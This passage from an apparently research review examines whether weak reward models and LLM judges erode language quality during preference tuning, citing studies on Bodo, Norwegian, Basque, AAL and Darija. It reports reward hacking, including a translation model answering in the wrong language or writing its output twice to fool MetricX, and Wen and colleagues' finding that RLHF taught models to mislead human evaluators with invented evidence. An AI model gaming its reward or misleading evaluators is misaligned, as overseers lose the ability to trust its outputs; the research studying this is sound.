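Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, had the best overall score in that test, at 76%. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four languages of eastern and northeastern India. They translated three English preference datasets and corrected the translations by hand. Each cell in the table gives the Skywork model's ordinary accuracy first, then its accuracy with worked examples in the prompt.

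| Language | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless) | WebGPT (factual answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54% → 64% | 50% → 63% | 52% → 58% |
| Santali | 44% → 68% | 61% → 66% | 46% → 60% |
| Manipuri | 48% → 63% | 59% → 68% | 49% → 62% |
| Odia | 63% → 78% | 50% → 67% | 53% → 66% |

A second, smaller reward model did no better. Across both models and all the tests, ordinary accuracy averages 52.7%, barely better than guessing. Perfect accuracy isn't a fair standard, since human raters often disagree even in English. Lucas and colleagues cite 49–50% for low-resource languages from earlier work.

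For one question, about how to hotwire a car, the Skywork reward model scored the safer answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45 versus −3.64). Such errors don't average out during training, because a reward model gives the same answer the same wrong score every time, whereas a person who is guessing will vary.

The improvement with examples suggests that the reward models have more ability in these languages than their ordinary scores show. A separate retrieval model chose the examples from related languages with more data, such as Hindi and Bengali. However, Ghosal and colleagues trained the retrieval model on labelled answers in the target language, and it picked different examples for each answer in a pair, so some of the improvement may come from that model. In any case, ordinary RLHF doesn't give the reward model such examples.

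### Does training on English ratings carry over?

When ratings in the target language are scarce, training a reward model on English ratings can work better than training it on translations of them. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared small Llama and Qwen reward models trained on 86,000 English pairs with others trained on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. On a translated benchmark, the English-trained models beat those trained in the target language every time, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. Hong and colleagues put the average advantage at 3–4%. Their explanation is that English training least disturbs the multilingual knowledge already in the model.

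This result helps people who can't afford to collect ratings in Korean, but it is limited evidence about low-resource languages because all four languages tested have plenty of text. The target-language models also learned from machine translations, so the experiment compares English originals with translated copies and doesn't test native speakers' ratings.

Much of the average gain from English training came from reasoning problems, which include programming. On Chinese chat, the English-trained models scored 14.0 and 11.1 points lower than the Chinese-trained ones. Without the reasoning problems, they would score two or three points lower overall. Even when English training gives better results, a large gap remains between accuracy in English and in Chinese. ArmoRM, an existing reward model that Hong and colleagues tested for comparison, got 90% right in English and 70% in Chinese.

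### Content or language?

A judge can score well on a translated benchmark without detecting bad grammar. In a typical safety pair, one answer refuses and the other gives instructions, so a judge can tell them apart by recognising a few words. The same system translated both answers, so clumsy wording is unlikely to separate them. These benchmarks therefore mainly test whether a judge can follow the content. Near-chance accuracy in Bodo is a more basic failure than the second link requires, because a reward model that can't tell which answer is safe is unlikely to identify the grammatical one.

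Translation quality also affects the results. Gureja and colleagues found that models scored 1–3% higher when the test was translated with Google Translate rather than an open translation model, so bad translations make judges look somewhat worse than they are. Son and colleagues had five reward models pick the best of 32 answers to competition mathematics problems in several languages. The models' rankings on MM-Eval, which relies less on translation, predicted their performance on this task (R² = 0.85), while their rankings on the fully translated M-RewardBench had almost no predictive value. This evidence is limited to five models and one subject, but it gives some reason to distrust fully translated tests.

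Part of M-RewardBench tests more directly whether a model can judge the quality of language, using translations that people had scored. When one translation was the best available and the other the worst, GPT-4o picked the better one 95% of the time from English into German and 98% of the time into Chinese. When people had rated the two translations more closely, its accuracy fell to 61% for German and 80% for Chinese. GPT-4o was a strong judge for its time, and it would be surprising if it recognised such fairly subtle differences better in Darija than in German.

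The other test measures whether judges penalise answers that mix languages. Son and colleagues had GPT-4o insert foreign words into good answers in seven languages, then checked whether judges scored the clean version higher. The results varied widely by judge. GPT-3.5 scored the clean version higher 54% of the time, GPT-4o 69%, the Skywork model 84% and Self-Taught Evaluator 98%.

Neither test pairs a correct answer in Darija, or any other low-resource language, with an ungrammatical version of the same answer, which would test the second link directly.

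### Scores that shift with the language

Judges also score the same content differently in different languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judges and reward models the same material in 23 languages. Languages with less available web text received higher scores. The rank correlation between score and amount of web text was −0.81 for reward models, and for prompted judges the difference between languages reached about half a point on a five-point scale. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic scored highest, and English was near the bottom.

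Accuracy figures don't show this difference in scores between languages. On safety questions, the Skywork model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, yet the same cut-off score accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Zhou and colleagues found that scores rose with the model's uncertainty about the text, though that didn't explain all of the difference. They describe the test material as professionally translated by people, but it came from M-RewardBench, which Gureja and colleagues made with Google Translate, so odd wording may have contributed to the uncertainty.

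A bonus for every Hindi answer to a Hindi prompt cancels out, because only differences between answers to the same prompt matter. In that case, a bonus for lower-resource languages doesn't undermine the third link, though it looks like the opposite of what the link requires. The bonus could matter if answers to the same prompt can be in different languages, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a model might raise its reward by switching languages. But they translated the prompt along with the answer, so they didn't measure how a reward model scores a Hindi answer to an English prompt, or a standard Arabic answer to a Darija one.

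A smaller gap between the scores for good and bad answers would matter more, because it weakens training towards good answers. Son and colleagues found this pattern when they tested judges on coherent and scrambled reading exercises in 122 languages. In languages with fewer resources, the coherent exercises scored lower and the scrambled ones scored higher. Prometheus 2, an open judge, gave one coherent exercise 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, with feedback that the question was unrelated to the passage. It gave a scrambled exercise 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, with positive feedback.

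### Judges that nobody checked

Much of the evidence about language loss relies on language models as judges, which researchers often use without checking how well they judge in the language concerned. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) searched the main archive of language-processing papers and found 650 that mentioned such judges. Only 49 of these also mentioned low-resource or multilingual settings, and 33 of the 49 used a language model to evaluate text.

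Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but not always in every language it judged. One team built a judge of dialogue for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and checked it against people only in English. Eight papers made no comparison, including three that used a judge for low-resource languages. In one of those three, GPT-4o was the only judge of Nepali text. None of the 33 papers covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá.

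Existing checks are discouraging. Doğruöz and colleagues cite a study by Fu and Liu that measured how consistently model judges decided the same cases across 25 languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was especially poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. Doğruöz and colleagues also cite a study that found GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those not written in Latin script.

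### Do judges favor the commoner form?

The closest test of the third link uses African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. Mire and colleagues rewrote 1,843 pairs of answers from an English benchmark in AAL, using a set of grammar and spelling rules, and scored both versions with 17 reward models. Accuracy was 4 points lower on average for the AAL versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

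The effect on the scores was larger. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation) from 0.44 to 1.03. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

Mire and colleagues also ran a test much like the Casablanca exchange, giving the reward models a prompt in AAL with a reply in either AAL or mainstream English. Every model scored the mainstream reply higher on average, with effect sizes (*d*) from 0.34 to 0.85 and a median of 0.55. If *d* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and the differences are normally distributed, the median effect means the mainstream reply won about 71% of the time, compared with 73% for standard Arabic among the invented raters in the earlier worked example.

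The pattern largely disappeared on text written by people. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in AAL with mainstream versions that people had written. Nine models significantly favored AAL and six favored mainstream English. These texts had no prompts and didn't look much like chatbot answers, which may account for some of the difference. Reward models may also favor originals over rewrites, as the AAL text was the rewrite in the first set but the original in the second. AAL speakers had rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at only 3 out of 5, so the large effects probably overstate the bias against the dialect.

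Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, had GPT-4o compare human-written texts with machine versions made by translating them into another language and back. They tested 200 items in each of 30 languages and counted only choices that stayed the same when they swapped the order. GPT-4o showed little bias towards the machine versions in high-resource languages but picked them much more often in low-resource ones. A machine version also tended to win when it was easier to predict from an English translation. The human texts were probably translations too, since Son and colleagues describe the collection they came from as human-translated. Even so, a judge that favors predictable wording could reward stilted text, which would undermine the Norwegian method.

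It is less clear whether human raters share this preference. Typicality bias, the preference for familiar text, gives a reason to expect it, but none of these studies measured it in raters of low-resource languages. Some evidence comes from a 2025 study, cited by Mire and colleagues, in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL below one that used standard English, including on trustworthiness and on how well it suited its role. If Moroccans feel the same way about a chatbot that writes Darija, native raters might choose standard Arabic even though they can judge Darija well. The third link would then hold without the second, and recruiting better-qualified raters wouldn't change the result.

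Good measurements show that reward models have poor accuracy in Bodo and Santali and that they prefer mainstream replies over machine-written AAL. We can only infer that both problems occur together in one language, or that human raters have either of them. A fairly cheap experiment could test this. Native speakers would write a few hundred answers in Darija, along with a garbled version and a standard Arabic version of each. Several reward models, and raters who do and don't know Darija, would then choose between the versions.

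## Does a weak judge spoil the language of the model it trains?

A judge's poor preferences harm a model's language only if the model learns them in training. The ideal test would be to train the same model several times, changing only the judge, and have native speakers compare each version's writing with the original model's. Few experiments come close to this. One, on Norwegian, found that the model didn't pick up the judge's bad writing. Another, on translation, found that a flawed reward made a model answer in the wrong language more than nine times out of ten.

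### Judges that write bad Norwegian

Samuel and colleagues started from NorMistral 11B, the Mistral Nemo base model with extra pretraining on Norwegian text. After the short pass over 1,000 English examples, they gave it prompts machine-translated into Norwegian. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and the judge, Mistral's chat version of Nemo, scored every answer from 1 to 10. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above their prompt's average. The judge's instructions covered correctness, tone, readability, safety, reasoning and length, but not whether the Norwegian was grammatical or natural.

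For comparison, they trained a second copy by SFT on the same prompts, paired with machine-translated answers. Five native speakers then compared the fluency of both models and the judge, two at a time, on 100 prompts. Each person spent 15 to 20 hours on the resulting 300 pairs. The model trained with the judge won 67.5% of its comparisons with the one trained on translations, counting a tie as half a win. About a third were ties, and it won about three-quarters of the rest.

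The trained model also beat the judge in 91.8% of comparisons. Some of that margin may come from responses in the wrong language, because annotators had instructions to mark down anything not in Norwegian. When Samuel and colleagues asked Nemo to describe Eurovision, using a prompt that reads the same in Norwegian and Danish, it answered in Danish.

They then repeated the training with eight different judges from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. They measured fluency with an automatic score instead of more human comparisons. The score matched the annotators' consensus 85.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for individual annotators. The judges' own Norwegian scored between 39 and 84 out of 100, while the models they trained all scored between 92 and 94. The correlation between the two was close to zero (0.067). Qwen 2.5 14B, the least fluent judge, produced a model that scored 93.1,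 and Llama 3.3 70B, the most fluent, produced one that scored 93.5.

Samuel and colleagues saw no clear relation with the judges' other skills either. In their figures, a judge's score on Norwegian writing tasks does correlate with the fluency of the model it trained, at about 0.77. But the trained models differ by only about two points, and with eight judges and three measures of skill, one high correlation could easily arise by chance.

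The evidence is weaker for seven of the eight judges, because native speakers read only the model trained with Nemo as the judge. The other models were scored only automatically. Samuel and colleagues built the scorer from NorMistral, so it may under-penalise habits that it shares with the models it scores. The native speakers also never compared the Nemo-trained model with the version before training. The claim that training preserved its fluency therefore rests on the automatic score, which stayed around 93 for most of a longer run.

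That score began lower, at 87.5, because the English examples used in SFT had made the model likely to answer short Norwegian prompts in English. The judge's instructions capped English replies at 2 points out of 10. Preference tuning reversed the drift towards English, with the model answering in Norwegian more reliably by step 25 and always by step 50.

Training on the model's own answers was less good at repairing flawed Norwegian. When the 1,000 starting examples were translations instead of English originals, the final model scored 91.0 rather than 94.2. Samuel and colleagues conclude that this kind of training preserves fluency but can't suddenly make a model fluent, at least when the reward doesn't measure fluency.

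### Why Norwegian is a favorable case

The stable fluency has two possible explanations. The judges' scores may have been unrelated to fluency, in which case the theory predicts no drift. Or the model may have produced so little stilted Norwegian that even a judge that scored it higher would have had hardly any to reward. The second explanation depends on the extra pretraining. A model with patchy Darija would produce plenty of garbled answers that its judge could reward. The KL penalty probably didn't keep the Norwegian fluent, since its weight was only 0.01.

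The judges were also weak only at writing Norwegian. They answered between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly on a Norwegian reading test, and they had an English reference answer for each prompt, so they could check the content against text in a language they knew well. In their checklist for model judges, Doğruöz and colleagues list general skill in a language and accuracy in judging it as separate things to validate. Samuel and colleagues measured the judges' reading, writing and fluency, but not how accurately they scored Norwegian answers.

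The penalty for English worked because almost any model can tell English from Norwegian. Danish would have been a harder test because written Danish and Norwegian are so similar, which would also have made it closer to the problem of telling Darija from standard Arabic.

Model judges were weak at evaluating Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026). Their scores correlated with native speakers' scores at 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correctness of the language, the last too low to distinguish from zero. On correctness, the judges ranked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers ranked YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B higher.

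Those scores were used to evaluate models, not to train them. Whether training on the scores would do harm depends on whether the judges scored at random or consistently favored some feature of bad Bashkir.

### Reward models from another language

Another way to weaken a judge is to train it in a different language from the one it judges. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish or Vietnamese, then used each one to tune summarisers in the other five languages. For chat in English, Spanish and Russian, they used the reward model only to pick the best of several answers. Reward models from another language usually helped. In the best cases, speakers of the language preferred the result to the SFT model's answer more than 70% of the time. Sometimes a reward model from another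 language did better than one trained in the same language.

The reward models' accuracy was a poor guide to their usefulness. The Vietnamese reward model was about as accurate on Vietnamese summaries as always guessing the more common label, yet training with it still produced better models. For each target language, Wu and colleagues ranked the reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the models trained with them. The correlation between the two rankings averaged only 0.1.

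A reward model may learn to give higher scores to particular words in its own language, which only a model writing in that language could exploit. The evidence for this is thin, since word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model judged text in its own language and 63% when it judged text in another.

Hong and colleagues got a similar result with DPO in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. A Qwen model generated four answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and the answers that a reward model scored highest and lowest formed a training pair. Pairs selected with English-trained reward models produced models at least as good as pairs selected with reward models trained in the target language. In Chinese, the resulting models performed equally well, even though the English-trained reward models were much less accurate on Chinese chat.

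A mediocre reward model can apparently be useful, at least if its mistakes aren't all biased in the same direction. But every language in these two papers has plenty of text, and Wu and colleagues warn that lower-resource languages may behave differently. Both papers also measured which answer was better overall, so a model could have won on content while its grammar got slightly worse.

### When the reward model is guessing

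In an older experiment that did include low-resource languages, Shen, Tan and colleagues (*The Language Barrier*, 2024) machine-translated an English preference dataset about helpful and harmless answers into nine languages. They used all ten versions together for SFT on Llama-2-7B, then to train a reward model, and finally for RLHF. The reward model's accuracy averaged 63.3% in English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, but 49.4%, no better than chance, in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

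The table gives average results for both groups of languages. An answer is relevant if it engages with the request, whether it complies or refuses. The harmful share is the proportion of relevant answers that are harmful.

| Model | Harmful, higher-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, higher-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
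| After SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| After SFT and RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

This RLHF run made the model worse in the low-resource languages. It started from the SFT model, so its own effect is the difference between the second and third rows. It undid 7.4 of the 9.8 points that SFT had gained on harmful answers, and it left the share of relevant answers slightly below the base model's. Shen and colleagues instead compare each tuned model with the base model, and on that comparison RLHF brought hardly any improvement.

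It's hard to blame the guessing, though, because RLHF worsened results on harmful answers even more in the higher-resource languages, by 8.6 points, and there the reward model was well above chance. But a single run covered all ten languages, so bad updates from the Hausa or Igbo prompts may have made the model worse in French too. Or the run may have gone badly in every language. Repeating it without the low-resource prompts, or with random scores for them, would help to tell these explanations apart.

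Lucas and colleagues still cite the reward model's near-chance accuracy in their 2026 diagnosis, describing it as a coin-flip signal during alignment, after which the gap between languages widens. The table doesn't fit that account very well, because the gap in harmful answers grew from 3.0 points to 13.2 during SFT, before the reward model was used in training, and then shrank slightly to 12.0 during RLHF.

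Meta's chat version, which also went through RLHF, gave a larger share of relevant answers than the base model in both groups. The share rose by 12 percentage points in the low-resource languages and by almost 58 in the others, so the gap between the groups became much wider. Meta didn't disclose which languages its safety data covered.

Shen and colleagues attribute the poor results to a shortage of low-resource text in pretraining. To support this, they applied the same SFT to ALMA, a version of Llama-2 with further multilingual pretraining. ALMA gave 2.4 points fewer harmful answers in low-resource and higher-resource languages alike, so the comparison doesn't show that low-resource languages particularly needed the extra text.

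These figures don't measure how well the models wrote, because GPT-4 classified English machine translations of the answers, and translation would hide most bad grammar in Hausa.

### A reward that ignored the requested language

*Mending the Holes* shows much clearer harm. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate without any example translations. Their reward was MetricX, an automatic metric that scores translations from −25 to 0. MetricX had ranked first for agreement with human ratings in a 2024 comparison, and it builds on a model pretrained on 101 languages.

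MetricX takes the original sentence and the translation as input, but not the language the user asked for. For an English sentence that should have been translated into Chinese, it gave a Korean translation −2.36, close to the top of its range, and an English paraphrase −3.08. Liu and colleagues report that repeating the source sentence can earn a perfect score.

They trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model that handles more than 100 languages, with this metric as its only reward, and then with two corrections. The first gives the lowest possible score to any output in the wrong language. The second compares the words of the original and the translation and lowers the score for omissions and additions. They tested 1,414 translation directions to and from seven languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili. The last two columns show overlap with human reference translations, where higher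 is better.

| Reward | Output in the wrong language | Overlap, from the seven languages | Overlap, into the seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.67% | 15.73 | 18.81 |
| MetricX alone | 92.43% | 1.47 | 3.27 |
| With language check | 3.96% | 12.38 | 13.71 |
| With language and word checks | 4.44% | 18.11 | 20.87 |

The model could translate before training, and only the reward differed between the runs, so the reward caused the collapse. This is the best evidence that a flawed reward can make a model stop using a language it knows. It also matches the theory that tuning amplifies habits the model already has. The odds of a wrong-language output rose from about 1 to 12 before training to about 12 to 1 after it. According to the formula for the ideal optimum, a reward advantage of only 0.05 points would produce this change at the KL weight of 0.01 that Liu and colleagues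 used. Their algorithm rescales the rewards within each prompt, so this figure is only a rough guide to how small a flaw can cause such a collapse.

But this failure differs somewhat from the one described in the claim about preference tuning. MetricX didn't account for which language the user wanted, and the languages involved were Chinese and Korean, which aren't low-resource. A rater who can't read Darija may well notice when an answer is in English instead, but is more likely to miss a switch to Standard Arabic.

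The language check fixed the problem with a program that recognises more than 1,600 languages. But Liu and colleagues found that it worked poorly on text that mixed languages, so they had to add a second tool to remove the foreign words first. A check for Darija would have to distinguish it from standard Arabic and accept it in either Arabic or Latin script.

Checking for the right language wasn't enough either. With the language check alone, translations from the seven languages scored 70.8 on xCOMET, a second learned metric, up from 65.7 before training, but their overlap with human translations fell. The translations averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 for the references, and Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in overlap to added material.

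A very small Qwen model exploited a different flaw. MetricX can also take a reference translation as input, so the model learned to write its translation twice, and the metric treated the second copy as the reference. The small model did this in 100% of cases, while the larger models never did.

With both corrections, the same kind of training helped low-resource languages. The share of translations into Swahili that were actually in Swahili rose from 83% to nearly 100%. For English to Kannada, human annotators preferred the trained model's translation 51% of the time and the original model's 10% of the time; the rest were ties. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 24%.

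### More approval without better answers

A reward can also go wrong when human judges know the language well but can't check the answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in English in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Native English speakers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program.

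Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading questions, one trained on general chat preferences and one on judgements of this specific task. After RLHF, human approval of answers to these questions rose by 9.4 points with the general reward model and 6.0 with the task-specific one. Approval of programs rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely changed, but the mistakes became more convincing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with the general reward model, people accepted the wrong answer 46.7% of the time before and 70.2% after. For programs, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

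The models had learned to invent more persuasive evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs became harder to read but often passed the simple tests that the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often. The likely cause is therefore the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

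A rater who can't read Darija is less able to judge an answer than someone with three minutes to check it against a long passage, so a similar effect seems plausible. The model would stop making mistakes that an outsider can spot, such as an English word in the middle of a sentence, and keep those that only a speaker would notice. Those raters would approve of more answers, and the developer would take this as progress. In the English study, though, the model failed to improve but didn't lose skill. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary how capable their evaluators were, so nobody knows how much stronger the effect would be with raters who can't read the answers at all.

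## Do base models do better than their tuned versions in the same language?

Several teams have compared base models with their tuned versions, and the results depend heavily on the model and on what the test measures. Two Llama models began answering Korean and Arabic questions in English after tuning, while Cohere's Command models got much better at replying in the user's language. Question-answering scores rose in some cases and fell in others. On grammar, tuned models did somewhat worse than their base versions, both in languages with a lot of text and in those with very little. Most of these comparisons test the effects of SFT and preference tuning together, so they can show that a loss occurred but not which stage caused it.

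### Staying in the user's language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for wrong-language responses in 15 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. In 2,600 prompts, the user writes in one language and expects a reply in the same language. Another 4,500 prompts are in English and ask for a reply in a different language.

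The benchmark has two main measures. The line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language, as judged by a language-identification program. The word-level pass rate is the share of those passing answers that contain no stray words. In languages with a non-Latin script, such as Arabic or Japanese, a single ordinary English word makes an answer fail. The word-level rate can mislead on its own. A model that answered 99 Arabic prompts in English and one entirely in Arabic would score 1% for lines and 100% for words.

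The table gives line-level pass rates for prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese that expect a reply in the same language.

| Model | Base, six languages | Tuned, six languages | Base, all 15 | Tuned, all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% | 97.5% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% | 94.8% | 46.0% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% | 86.3% | 98.6% |
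| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% | 82.1% | 99.2% |

Neither tuned Llama model gave any answers wholly in Korean. The share of answers wholly in Spanish changed little from base to tuned model, falling from 98.0% to 95.7% for Llama 2 and rising from 96.6% to 98.3% for Llama 3.

Explicitly asking for a language didn't always help. When asked in English to answer in Korean, the tuned Llama 3 did so less than 1% of the time. When asked in English to answer in Hindi, it did so 46% of the time, compared with 23% when the prompt was in Hindi. At least in Korean, the problem looks worse than a change in the default language, since an explicit request should fix that.

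A base model given Korean text will naturally produce more Korean text, so it can score high without answering the question. The Llama results therefore show that tuning changed the output language, but not that the base model's Korean answers were good. Marchisio and colleagues note that Command R's base model often translated an instruction instead of following it, which may be one reason it scored lower than the Llama base models.

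The problem can also be fixed. After tuning, the next release, Llama 3.1 70B, passed 99.0% of the time across all 15 languages. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) ran the same benchmark on the smaller Llama 3 8B. The standard tuned model passed 36.5% of the time, while a version tuned on multilingual data passed 96.8%. So the collapse seems to come from particular ways of tuning.

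None of the 15 languages is truly low-resource. Korean and Hindi, for example, have far more text than Hausa. The benchmark also tests only standard varieties, and a program that detects English in a Korean answer doesn't measure whether the Korean is natural.

### One base model, tuned with and without other languages

Marchisio and colleagues suspected that Llama's tuning data contained too much English. To test this, they tuned Command R's base model twice, once with only English data and once with other languages mixed in. The multilingual data was still 90% English for SFT and half English for preference tuning, and most of the added material was machine-translated.

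| Version of Command R | Line-level pass rate (15 languages) | Word-level pass rate (6 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| Base model with five worked examples | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| English SFT | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| English SFT, then English preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Multilingual SFT, then multilingual preference tuning | 98.9% | 93.4% |

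English-only tuning lowered the line-level rate by 11.9 points, 8.4 from SFT and 3.5 from preference tuning. Preference tuning had the larger effect on the word-level rate, which measures stray words, lowering it by 5.3 points compared with 2.5 for SFT. A small amount of multilingual data almost eliminated the line-level problem, but preference tuning still lowered the word-level rate by 2.1 points.

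It isn't clear why preference tuning led to more stray words. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that DPO may favor rare or unseen words because it tends to make both answers in a pair less likely, but they didn't test this.

English SFT had large effects in opposite directions across languages, which the averages hide. It cut the line-level rate from 95% to 54% in Arabic and from 95% to 68% in Russian, but raised it from 74% to 96% in Italian and from 68% to 82% in Chinese, even though the training data was entirely in English. English preference tuning then lowered the rate by another 13 or 14 points in Hindi and Turkish and left it unchanged in Arabic. Some of that drop could be chance, since Hindi and Turkish had only about 100 prompts each.

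The English preference data contained no Hindi answers, so any loss in Hindi came from training on English, not from raters approving bad Hindi. The experiment is good evidence that preference tuning can make responses in the wrong language more common, but it doesn't test the second part of the claim, that raters can't tell correct text from plausible text.

Preference tuning also made the models better at following explicit requests to answer in another language, even as stray words became more common. On English prompts with such requests, it raised the line-level rate from 78.3% to 85.7% in the English-only version and from 78.2% to 89.4% in the multilingual one.

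The table has only one training run per row, so it is hard to judge how large a change must be to be meaningful. Five repeated tests of the finished Command R gave line-level rates between 98.3% and 98.8% and word-level rates between 95.1% and 96.5%. The rise from 98.3% to 98.9% after multilingual preference tuning is therefore negligible. The 2.1-point drop in the word-level rate is a bit larger than the variation between tests, but repeated tests don't show how much a second training run might differ.

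The second row of the table is evidence for the claim's first link, that the base model has the skill. Given five worked examples, the base model stayed in the right language almost every time. The examples were in languages other than the one being tested, so they showed the model the task but not the language. However, a single example lowered the finished Command R's line-level rate from 98.6% to 68.3%, and from 99.5% to 5.5% in English, so giving both models the same examples would have made Command R's tuning look very harmful.

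*English is Not All You Need* (2026), which tests reasoning and tool use, also supports the use of multilingual data. It reports that English-centred tuning is usually not the best choice, and that adding languages improves results in all of them, including English. However, low-resource languages unlike those in the training data saw limited benefit unless they were included themselves.

### Question answering in nine languages and three Englishes

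Ryan and colleagues tested models at each stage, so their results help separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. They tested two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and four chat models built from them. The intermediate SFT version was available for every chat model except Llama 2 Chat.

Llama 2 Chat had the largest of the four losses in Bengali question answering described earlier, followed by Zephyr (9.7%), Tülu 2 (8.2%) and Starling. Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most of the other eight languages, which include Swahili and Telugu, while Zephyr declined in most of them.

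Starling and Zephyr both started from Mistral, so the base model can't be the reason one improved and the other declined. Ryan and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. Zephyr's was 99.9% English and had no Bengali. Tülu 2's developers had also meant to use English, but 13.1% of their examples were in other languages. Most came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, a source that Starling's SFT data also drew on. The explanation fits the Command R experiment, where 10% multilingual data made a similar difference. The direct test would be to retrain Tülu 2 without the accidental non-English examples, which nobody has done.

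Preference tuning had much less effect than SFT on the word-guessing game in American, Nigerian and Indian English. For Zephyr, SFT raised accuracy by 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian and 15.2 on Indian. Preference tuning then significantly raised accuracy on American English again. For Starling, none of the changes from preference tuning were significant, although Nigerian English had the largest drop. So preference tuning may have slightly widened the gap between dialects, but it didn't clearly reduce accuracy in any of them.

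These results cannot isolate the effect of human raters. GPT-4 supplied the preference judgements for Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr. Only Llama 2 Chat learned from people's choices, and Meta never released its SFT version. The results are also limited evidence about low-resource languages, because Indian and Nigerian English are varieties of the best-resourced language.

### Better answers in Basque

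Basque has about a thousandth as much web text as English, so it is a more realistic test case for low-resource languages. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Latxa 3.1 8B, a Llama model with extra training on Basque. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5.

The tuned model averaged 4.57. The base model averaged 2.98 when it received only the question, and 3.99 when the prompt also contained general instructions and three worked examples. Adding the instructions and examples closed almost two-thirds of the gap without changing the model's weights.

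The average covers helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and how engaging an answer is, but not grammar. The base model with examples fell furthest behind the tuned model on depth, scoring 3.55 against 4.44. The two were almost level on whether the answer was in Basque, at 4.89 and 4.93. Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern in English, where the tuned version scored 4.62 and the base version scored 3.85 with examples and 3.45 without. Tuning seems mainly to have taught both models how to give a full answer. A model that learned this would score higher even if its Basque got slightly worse.

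The Basque pair may not be a strict before-and-after comparison either. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), who developed the Latxa models, got their best results by training Meta's already tuned Llama 3.1 on Basque text. If the tuned Latxa was made this way, it shares an origin with the Basque base model but was not built from it. It also had no preference tuning in Basque, only whatever carried over from Meta's model.

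Sainz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1's base and tuned versions on the same Basque text and instructions. The model that started from the tuned version did better on benchmarks and in a public vote, in which about 1,680 Basque speakers made 12,890 comparisons. This counts against one version of the claim, since Meta's tuning evidently hadn't left the model less able to learn Basque. Without training on the Basque text, the tuned 8B model got low ratings from the speakers for its language, but they didn't rate the original base model, so the low score can't show that tuning caused a loss.

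### Has tuning widened the gap between languages?

Sainz and colleagues also write that English-focused post-training has widened the performance gap between languages. They give no source for this, but they cite a leaderboard for Spanish and the other languages of Spain in the sentence before it. In *La Leaderboard*, Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025) ran 50 models on 66 datasets and found no correlation between a model's performance and whether it was base or tuned.

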